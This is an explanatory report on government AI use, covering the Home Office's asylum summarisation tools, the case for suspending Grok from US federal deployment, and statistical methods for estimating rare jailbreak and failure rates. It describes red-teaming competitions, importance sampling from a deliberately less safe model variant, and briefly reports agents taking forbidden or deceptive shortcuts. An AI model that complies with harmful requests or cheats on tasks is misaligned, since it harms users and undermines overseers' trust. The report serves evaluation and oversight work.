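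The barristers' argument about fairness applies most directly to notice and correction. Claimants can already obtain the transcript of their interview, but not the summary that the caseworker reads. Because a wrong decision could return someone to persecution, the barristers think claimants have a common-law right to know that the department is using AI and how it is using it, and to see the summaries. They conclude that not telling claimants is likely to be unlawful.

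They also rely on a 2000 case, Karanakaran, in which Lord Justice Sedley held that asylum decision-makers must "take everything material into account". If a caseworker relies on a summary that omits an important fact and does not properly read the transcript, the decision may be unlawful. This duty applies to each claim separately, so the department cannot answer a complaint about one case by pointing to its record in others. The barristers add that before adopting the tools, the Home Office had to make reasonable inquiries into their accuracy, their risk of bias and the alternatives.

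UK data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to know how an organisation uses their data, to see it and to correct it. A summary of what someone said about their religion or sexuality is personal data. The barristers argue that an inaccurate summary therefore breaches the law, as does failing to explain the tool or refusing to let the claimant see and correct its output. The law has an immigration exemption, but it applies only where these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The barristers could not see how showing claimants a summary of their own words would do that.

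The argument about equality is more tentative. Public bodies must properly consider how their actions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. The Home Office says that it completed assessments showing it had complied, but that the summarisation pilot was too small to test for differences across all characteristics. The barristers said they could not be satisfied that the department had met the duty, because it had not published the assessments, but they did not conclude that it had breached the duty.

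The barristers also compared the tools with the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, guidance that the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. Under the Playbook, departments should understand AI's limits, keep meaningful human control and be open about how they use it. People must validate any high-risk decision that AI influences, and those affected must know about the AI and be able to challenge the decision. The barristers concluded that the Home Office was not following important parts of the Playbook, or that there was serious reason to doubt that it was.

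They concede that the department probably has no direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole, but they expect courts to use it when judging whether the department acted reasonably and fairly. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for the campaign, that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. That is a fair explanation for the pilots, which ended before the Playbook came out, but both full rollouts came later.

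The barristers suggest a tool that labels the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs where the claimant describes being tortured. The tool could still miss a paragraph, but a caseworker who followed its references would read the claimant's own words.

### The Home Office's case

The Home Office mainly argues that the tool assists officials, who make the decisions. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* states that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks ask whether they considered every document submitted. The department gave the same reason for not informing claimants, saying that the summary is an extra aid and does not replace the transcript. Claimants also get a written decision and can usually appeal against a refusal. The department could compare the summary to a colleague's note on the front of a file, which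 nobody would expect it to send to the claimant.

The barristers accept part of this argument. They agree that overlooked evidence is not an issue if a caseworker uses the summary as an aid but properly considers all the source material. They also say that human rights law does not necessarily rule out AI in asylum decisions if there are suitable safeguards and an official makes the decision.

Delay harms claimants too. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for an initial decision. Someone with a good claim who waits another six months has lost those months even if the decision is right. The human-baseline argument also applies to existing decisions. Tuckett calculated from the Home Office's own quality checks that only 54% of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, and that 6% were unsatisfactory and wrong. A summary could help a tired caseworker notice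 a detail they would otherwise miss in a long document. Suspending the tools might also push staff towards unapproved ones, since the inspectors found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews.

This case depends heavily on caseworkers reading the transcript properly. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved came from the time spent reviewing it, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes too far, because a good outline can help someone read faster, and some caseworkers used the summary to remind themselves of a case. But caseworkers are under pressure, and in the inspectorate's survey 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, while only 2% said quality. The Labour MP Tony Vaughan KC, quoted in Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions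 under fire*, said AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents".

According to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, since a caseworker could read both the summary and the transcript without comparing them. Research is needed to find out how often people catch errors in these conditions, even if a rule requires them to read everything.

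The Home Office has also not shown that the summarisation tool has shortened the wait for decisions. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing or the mix of cases may explain these changes, so they do not show that the tool slowed decisions. But they weaken the argument that suspending it would leave claimants waiting longer.

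Appeals protect claimants only after a decision has been made. A tribunal judge can examine the evidence and overturn a refusal even if nobody knows why the caseworker got it wrong. But a claimant who doesn't know about the summary cannot ask for it to be corrected before the decision, when a correction would be quickest.

### What error rate would satisfy each side

The Home Office has not published a maximum failure rate for the summaries. If caseworkers read everything, a faulty summary mostly wastes their time, and the department could tolerate many of them. Suppose a good summary saves 23 minutes and a bad one adds 30. The tool would save time overall until 43% of summaries were bad (23 ÷ 53). At a failure rate of 22%, it would still save about 11 minutes per case. A limit based only on efficiency would therefore be far too loose if caseworkers sometimes rely on the summary.

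The barristers called the pilot's 9% "worryingly high" and criticised the Home Office for not saying what rate would be adequate, but they did not propose one. Their data protection argument, read literally, allows no errors, because every inaccurate summary of personal data would be a breach. They also object that claimants don't know about the tool, which perfect accuracy would not fix. Open Rights Group wants both tools suspended and independently audited. It is campaigning for a ban regardless of the error rate, although its formal recommendations do not rule out AI after proper consultation and full compliance with the law.

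Both sides could accept more if the Home Office added references to the transcript and showed each claimant the summary before deciding. It would have to pay for translation and allow time for replies, which would use up some of the time saved. Some claimants might also try to improve their account instead of correcting the summary, so staff would need to check disputed points against the interview transcript or recording. But the corrections would show the department, across far more than 203 cases, how often its summaries leave out something that matters.

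## The case that some failures should bar a model from government use

Some people think certain failures should bar a model from government use, however rare they are and whatever the government wants the model for. A sexualised image of a real child does harm as soon as it exists, and no appeal or warning label can undo that. A tool that makes ten million images a day and fails once in a million would still produce ten such images daily. By contrast, a claimant who sees a faulty summary of their asylum interview can ask for a correction before anyone decides the case.

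*The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, by J.B. Branch of the US campaign group Public Citizen, calls on federal agencies to stop using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, until they have completed a full safety review. Branch made this call in early 2026, after Grok had generated large numbers of sexualised images of women and apparent minors.

### Severe, foreseeable and inadequately fixed

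Branch argues that the failure was severe because the ban on sexual images of minors is among the clearest limits governments place on technology. The European Union, India and Malaysia began inquiries. California's attorney general opened an investigation and demanded that xAI stop the creation of such images. These steps do not prove that xAI broke the law, but Branch thinks agencies need not wait for proof, because a suspension is a reversible precaution rather than a punishment.

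Branch also argues that xAI could have foreseen the failure. In February 2025 Musk invited users to post their most "unhinged" explicit Grok output. Months later, after Grok had praised Hitler, Musk conceded that Grok could be "too compliant to user prompts". More than 30 organisations had written to the White House with concerns about Grok's safeguards. These events are good evidence that people knew the safeguards were weak, but not as good evidence that anyone predicted these particular images.

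The last premise is that xAI did not properly fix the problem. The company said it had added safeguards, but Branch cites independent tests in which people could still get sexualised images, particularly from Grok's own website and app. Branch argues that agencies cannot trust the company's assurances if the safeguards did not work, and that the company's standards are too low for government if they worked only in some places.

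Branch also argues that because the US government is the world's largest buyer of technology, its adoption of a product signals to everyone else that the risks are tolerable. Someone who accepts this could oppose the purchase even if Grok never gave a civil servant a bad answer.

### What the federal rules require

Branch relies on guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The main memorandum is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services.

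Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer from outside the project checks the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, offer human review and an appeal. It must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements, or whose risks it cannot properly reduce.

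M-25-21 allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. It also exempts certified small pilots and does not cover national security systems.

These duties apply to particular uses, not to a model as a whole. An agency that relied on Grok to decide who gets a benefit would have to meet them, but one that used it to shorten press releases probably would not. Agencies also had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the requirements, and Branch wrote before that deadline. M-25-21 therefore gives good support to Branch's claim that agencies could suspend Grok, but much less to the claim that they had to.

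The other memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), uses purchasing contracts to address ideological bias. It carries out an order from President Trump that the language models agencies buy should be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. They should write contracts that let them dismiss a vendor that refuses to correct a breach.

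M-26-04 applies more clearly to an earlier Grok scandal than to the sexualised images. In July 2025, Grok gave antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers on the social network X after someone apparently added an instruction that it should "not shy away" from certain claims. Sexualised images do not obviously breach either of M-26-04's principles, and agencies have to apply the guidance to image tools only "where practicable". Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, also criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

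In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, introduced a contract clause that lets the government test a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend it at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with the problem. The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factually. Vendors have seven days to report any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, so an agency could use a less safe model for a week without knowing.

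| | M-25-21 | M-26-04 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Agencies' uses of AI, mainly high-impact ones | Language models that agencies buy | AI bought under GSA contracts |
| Grounds for stopping | Unmet requirements, or risks the agency cannot reduce | A vendor's refusal to correct a breach | The government's own decision |
| Maximum failure rate | None | None | None reported |

Neither memorandum sets a numerical failure rate. M-25-21 requires a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate. Agencies also have some freedom to decide which uses count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks tools that help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the category that needs extra scrutiny.

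### How Grok entered government

Some officials had doubts about Grok before either scandal. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that the National Security Agency reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security concerns specific to Grok. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use the model, partly because xAI had not tried hard enough to break its own safeguards.

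GSA began testing Grok in summer 2025. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* describes how the agency tests a model with different system prompts, the instructions that a deployer adds to every conversation. Testers first use no system prompt, then an ordinary one, and then a "negative" one, presumably written to encourage bad behaviour. A safety board considers each model family's results. This design is sensible for Grok because its antisemitic answers had followed a change to its instructions.

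The testers tried to reproduce those answers in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and find their cause. According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, GSA decided that Grok 4 could be used within its safety guidelines, and promised to keep monitoring it. In September 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents, under an offer that runs until March 2027.

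Agencies could buy Grok through GSA, but GSA did not put it on USAi, its platform where federal staff can try models from several companies. The Wall Street Journal reports that in early 2026 officials received orders to add xAI's logo to the site, but that Grok stayed off, largely because of safety concerns.

By then GSA's AI team had sent senior officials an internal report on Grok. It found that the model's safety failures were not limited to unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". This finding and the one behind the September decision could both be correct, despite their apparent conflict. A model may comply with harmful requests when it has no system prompt or filters, and refuse them when a deployer adds both. In practice, it matters which configuration each agency uses and whether anyone has tested it.

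The Defense Department added Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI portal, on 31 August, even though its own responsible AI team had circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government standards. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, left in early 2026, reportedly in part because safety had become an afterthought. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok had clearance for sensitive unclassified information. That clearance concerns the security of the system that holds the data, so it is not evidence about the model's answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, puts the number of people who can now use Grok at 3 million.

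Four weeks later Grok reached the public through the America.gov chatbot, which GSA runs. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites. For now it only answers questions and provides links, but the government plans to let people apply for services through it in 2027. The government has not suspended Grok, and uses it much more widely than it did when Branch wrote.

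GSA's tests are also becoming more important. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reports that GSA now charges agencies for USAi and promises to handle the "boring" work of buying and testing models. Agencies then don't each have to run the same tests, but if GSA misses a fault, every agency that relies on its tests will miss it too.

### The case for keeping Grok

GSA can fairly say it did much of what critics ask for. It delayed the agreement after the antisemitic answers, tried to reproduce them, and approved a particular model only after testing. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told The Wall Street Journal that the agency rigorously evaluates the leading models, including xAI's, through a comprehensive internal review.

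xAI also responded to the scandal over images. In January 2026 Musk announced that only paying customers could use the image tools. According to Branch, Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok, and said that the company fixes the fault immediately when a user tricks the model into an unexpected result. Charging for a tool does not make it safe, but it reduces the number of users and probably makes abusers easier to trace.

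The most persuasive point is that a failure in a public image tool may be weak evidence of how a restricted government system would perform. An official who signs in under their own name to summarise regulations would risk their job by asking for illegal pictures. They also don't need an image generator, so the agency could leave it out.

How much the scandal should worry such an agency depends on what caused it. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is careless about safety in general. The chance that it is careless, given a public failure of this kind, is:

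P(careless | failure) = P(careless) × P(failure | careless) / P(failure)

If 60% of careless developers and 5% of careful ones would have such a failure, the chance that the developer is careless rises from 20% to 75%, and the agency should worry about everything the developer makes. But perhaps the images resulted mainly from a commercial decision to allow more sexual content, which a developer that was careful about other risks might also have made. If 30% of careful developers would have had the same failure, the chance rises only to 33%. GSA's internal report describes a general tendency to comply with unsafe requests, which supports carelessness as the explanation.

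Defenders can also point out that every model fails sometimes. GAO's covert testers got usable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Branch replies that flaws in other models do not excuse Grok's. That is true, but a fair rule must treat all models the same way. Branch calls it a governance failure that people can get Grok to make such images at all, even through manipulation or adversarial methods. Applying that standard to every kind of severe harm might leave the government with no models to use.

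Branch has a stronger point about how easily people got the images, because ease of misuse differs between models. FAR.AI's testers easily defeated Grok 4.5's safeguards but could not defeat those on two other leading models. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Grok, so a bar based on that test would have excluded it too.

An agency would at least lose fairly little by suspending a model if it could switch to another company's. Suspension would still have some drawbacks, since officials found Grok good at playing the enemy in war games, and the Pentagon wants to avoid depending on one supplier.

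### What a bar could rest on

A government could publish a short list of outputs that disqualify a model, starting with sexual images of minors. Developers would know the rule in advance, and nobody would have to decide how many such images are acceptable, as they would under a fixed limit on risk. But the rule would have to specify how hard a tester may try, because an image that anyone can get with a plain request shows a much worse failure than one that takes a specialist seven hours. The government would therefore still have to measure effort, even if it didn't measure a failure rate.

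A government could also bar a model because its developer responded poorly to a failure. A developer that ignores warnings, or announces a fix that works on only some of its products, gives a buyer good reason to expect more trouble. OpenAI, by contrast, corrected the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing the model. This standard can apply to every company even though every model fails. The current rules cover it only in part. M-26-04 provides for dismissing a vendor that refuses to act, but xAI did act and, on Branch's account, did too little.

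Judging a company's conduct also gives officials room to favour some suppliers and punish others. Branch expects critics to call a suspension of Grok an attack on a conservative platform. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows the risk to a company that is out of favour. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products. As Vincent reports, a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that these actions were "illegal and baseless". The case was not about unwanted outputs, but any agency that excludes a developer should expect to defend its evidence in court.

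The strongest ground for suspending a model is the lack of tests that outsiders can check. An agency would ask xAI for test results from the configuration the agency plans to use, and suspend Grok until independent testers had repeated the tests. It would not have to prove that Grok will fail in government. Branch similarly concludes that Grok should be paused until it can "credibly demonstrate" that it meets basic requirements. The same rule would apply to a developer that had never had a scandal, and a suspended company would know what it had to do to be reinstated.

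GSA's new clause lets it do this. But the public learned of GSA's favourable conclusion about Grok from an unnamed official, and of its unfavourable one from a newspaper's account of an internal report. If GSA published both sets of results, outsiders could see whether the "unguarded configurations" resemble anything that agencies use.

Whether a bar lasts also depends on who can lift it. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the list of prohibited uses. An agency that wanted a bar to last could require a second official to approve any waiver, and could publish the reasons for it.

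## Whether a low failure rate can be demonstrated and compared

An agency that suspends a model until independent testers have checked it must decide how much testing is enough. Even if a test finds no failures, the model's failure rate could still be too high for the agency's purposes.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in each of n trials, and the trials are independent and representative of real use. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set the chance of n successes in a row at 5%:

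(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. All 508 attempts to defeat GOV.UK Chat's safeguards failed, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/508, or about one successful attempt in 170 (0.6%). *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious limit of about 3.7/n, which would be 0.7% for GOV.UK Chat.

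Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot received 657,000 questions in under ten weeks, and collecting 3 million at that rate would take about ten months. If a person took two minutes to mark each answer, marking them all would take 100,000 hours.

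A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in a million answers would get through 3 million without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that fails once in 10 million would do so 74% of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester can still show that the system meets the target but needs over 50% more trials.

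### Why attacks don't fit the rule

For ordinary questions, a department can meet the rule's assumptions fairly well by randomly sampling the questions people really ask. Attacks fit the assumptions less well, because people copy each other's methods and change the ones that fail. Suppose the 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat used only 50 different tricks, and each trick either always works or never does. The test would then amount to 50 trials, and the upper limit would be 6%.

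Attacks can be far from independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports on a November competition in which 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Of those messages, 2.8% broke a model's safeguards. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 165 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 each on average, but only 1,179 of them (26%) ever succeeded. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that success depended heavily on who was attacking and what they had already found.

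The attempts may not be representative either, because testers cannot try methods that have not been invented yet. For attacks, the rule therefore gives an upper limit only on the success rate of further attempts of the same kind.

### Forecasting from the worst results in a small test

If testers try each request once, a request that a model refuses 99,999 times in 100,000 will probably look the same as one it always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted output on any one attempt. It then uses the highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of requests.

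They start with a few hundred requests and estimate the elicitation probability of each. They can do this by generating many answers, or more cheaply by calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer. They keep the ten highest probabilities and convert each one, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives the forecast. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, the line amounts to:

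−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten worst results. Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 10⁸ tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and will fall by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 should succeed about once in 32,000 tries (10^4.5), and the worst in 100,000 about once in 2,400. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced no failures, but the developer could predict from the forecast that some would occur with more requests.

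Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this with machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the results. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

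Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same source. An attacker who studies the model and adapts breaks this assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test that case. They also never forecast more than about a thousand times beyond their sample, whereas a developer that tests 1,000 requests and then serves a billion would be forecasting a million times beyond its own. Jones and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on live traffic, which would keep the sample closer to what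 people ask.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

These forecasts need an accurate elicitation probability for each request, and measuring a very small probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) propose different ways to estimate these probabilities.

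Checking only one answer per request can miss many of the requests that can produce harmful output. In one study, five small models that anyone can download received 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. After 10,000 random answers to each, 74% had done so at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

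To avoid generating 10,000 answers every time, the researchers make a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activations. They generate answers from this version and have a judge mark which are harmful. Then they correct for having used the wrong model, by weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely the real model was to write it. This technique is called importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability that the real model writes answer x, q(x) the probability that the less safe version does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k answers is:

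(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the less safe version does so half the time. Out of 500 answers from the less safe version, about 250 will be harmful. If each of those was 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate. If the researchers had instead tested 500 answers from the real model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

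In their tests, this method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It works well only if the less safe version fails in the same ways as the real model. If the real model has a kind of failure that the less safe version hardly ever produces, a modest sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Researchers can reduce this risk by blending the two models or by letting the real model finish an answer that the less safe version began. The method also requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so Anthropic could use it on Claude but a department that only rents access to Claude could not. The tests covered single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

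Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without optimizing them to elicit harmful answers. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, got a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 about once in a million tries, while its worst rewording got one about once in five. Even a precise estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how often a model will fail when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

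The researchers also used estimates from 30% of these rewordings to reliably predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of nearly every request would have been in both groups. Predicting the risk from a new subject would be harder.

### Bounds that can prove a model unsafe

Importance sampling gives an estimate that could be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a figure for a given request and prove that the true failure rate cannot be below it.

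One method finds a minimum failure rate by treating the possible answers as a tree. Each token is a branch, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities along the way. If a model chooses a first word with probability 0.1, a second with 0.02 and a third with 0.5, it will write those three words once in 1,000 answers on average. If those words already amount to a harmful answer, the failure rate must be at least 0.1%. A search program follows the branches most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Branches it never explores can only increase the total, so even a bad search gives a valid minimum.

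In one test, the researchers asked a small Llama model for help with an explosive. Ordinary sampling produced no failures, so they could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below about 5%. With the same amount of computation, the tree search showed that the failure rate was at least four in ten million. This proves that the model can fail, but leaves an enormous range of possible failure rates.

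A minimum for the failure rate can disprove a claim of safety but can't establish one. Proving by the same approach that a model fails less than once in a million answers would require exploring branches that together make up more than 99.9999% of the probability and finding them harmless, and there are far too many possible answers to do that.

The method also assumes that once an answer has become harmful, nothing the model adds can make it harmless. This is reasonable for a weapon recipe, but not for omissions, which matter a lot in public services, because nobody can tell whether an answer about benefits has left out a condition until the answer is finished.

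### Asking the same questions many times

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's weights, so a department could do it itself. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows an approach from electronics, where engineers stress components to make them fail sooner. Broadwater gave four models the same 90 requests, covering 18 kinds of risk. At a temperature of zero, each model answered each request 100 times.

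Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, on a conventional test with three answers per request. With 100 answers per request, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. But both the failure rates and the gap between the models depended on what counted as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Gemma's rate ÷ GPT-OSS's |
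|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were answers that did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if they gave no harmful instructions. Under Broadwater's definition, an answer that offered only safe, general information would count as a failure, but OpenAI now trains its models to give such answers instead of flat refusals and regards this as an improvement. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which would annoy a user but probably not endanger anyone.

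The number of answers cannot fully explain the difference between the two tests, although Broadwater attributes the difference to it. Taking more answers makes an estimate steadier but does not raise it on average. On the scale used for the conventional test, Gemma's 100-answer results come to about 0.88, well below 0.978. The tests must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the answers were marked.

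Repetition is also a poor substitute for variety. If answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation ρ, then n answers, made up of m to each request, are worth only about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Each model gave 9,000 answers. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, these would provide about as much information as 180 independent answers. A department with the budget to mark 9,000 answers would learn more about its overall failure rate from 9,000 different questions. Repeating a question is more useful for checking whether a model reliably answers an important question, such as one about asylum support.

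Broadwater also converts the failure rates into expected failures, about 19,500 per 100,000 queries for Gemma. That estimate would be right only if the 100,000 queries were like the 90 in the test, nearly all of which concerned harmful or sensitive subjects.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of these methods depend on an LLM judge, since people cannot mark millions of answers. A judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and ten (0.1%) are failures. The judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. It will flag nine real failures and about 100 good answers, so the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true one.

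Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If α is the true failure rate, T the share of failures that the judge catches and F the share of good answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate M will on average be:

M = Tα + F(1 − α)

Rearranging this gives a correction:

α = (M − F) / (T − F)

In the example, (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) gives 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of F, the share of good answers the judge wrongly flags. If F is actually 0.9%, the same measurement implies a true rate of 0.21%, and if F is 1.1%, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero. Estimating F to within 0.05 percentage points would require checking the judge against about 150,000 good answers.

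Having people check only the answers that the judge flags takes much less work. In the example, they would read 109 answers and find the nine real failures. Dividing nine by the judge's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of ten failures in total. The department would still need to know the catch rate, which it could estimate by planting known failures among the answers. These would have to be realistic, because a judge that spots every invented benefit may still overlook an omitted condition.

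The problem nearly disappears at higher failure rates. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are failures, the same judge will report 9.9%, because the failures it misses roughly cancel out its false alarms. An automated judge may therefore be good enough to track a chatbot's overall accuracy but useless for checking a claim of one serious error in 1,000.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless because the rates measure different things. In one case, researchers reported that their own attack on an older Llama model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established attack. They generated one answer per request for the established attack, but 392 for their own, from which they picked the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one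 success in 392 independent tries is 98%, so much of the difference could have come from the number of tries.

To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from another study and sent them to a small Llama 2 model without using any attack. With 50 tries per request and a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, researchers who claim that an attack is effective should at least show that it works better than making the plain request 50 times.

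The requests also have to be ones that a model should refuse. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one asking how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues considered ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A model that sensibly answered the other nine would have looked unsafe.

Even when the same judge scores two models, its errors can differ between them. In one example, two systems both fail 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Yet it measures a failure rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because its errors are more often missed failures on the first and false alarms on the second. Similarly, Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely that judges often mistook for compliance. A fair comparison therefore needs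 the same requests, the same number of attempts, and a judge whose errors have been measured separately for each model.

Grades can hide these details. MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives models one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, on its AILuminate safety benchmark. In the first version, from December 2024, a model graded Good gave 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a set of reference models, so one Good model could give three times as many unsafe answers as another. Excellent required fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers. MLCommons used automated judges, and if they had wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a model that gave no unsafe answers would have missed Excellent unless MLCommons corrected for the error.

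### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's tracker meets more of these conditions than most published comparisons. The company runs new models on its own benchmarks, keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and states the unit of each result. Results for chemical and biological weapons give the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards, while those for cheating give the share of runs in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks) took a forbidden or deceptive shortcut.

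| Model | Chemical: per attempt | Biological: per attempt | Cheating: per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

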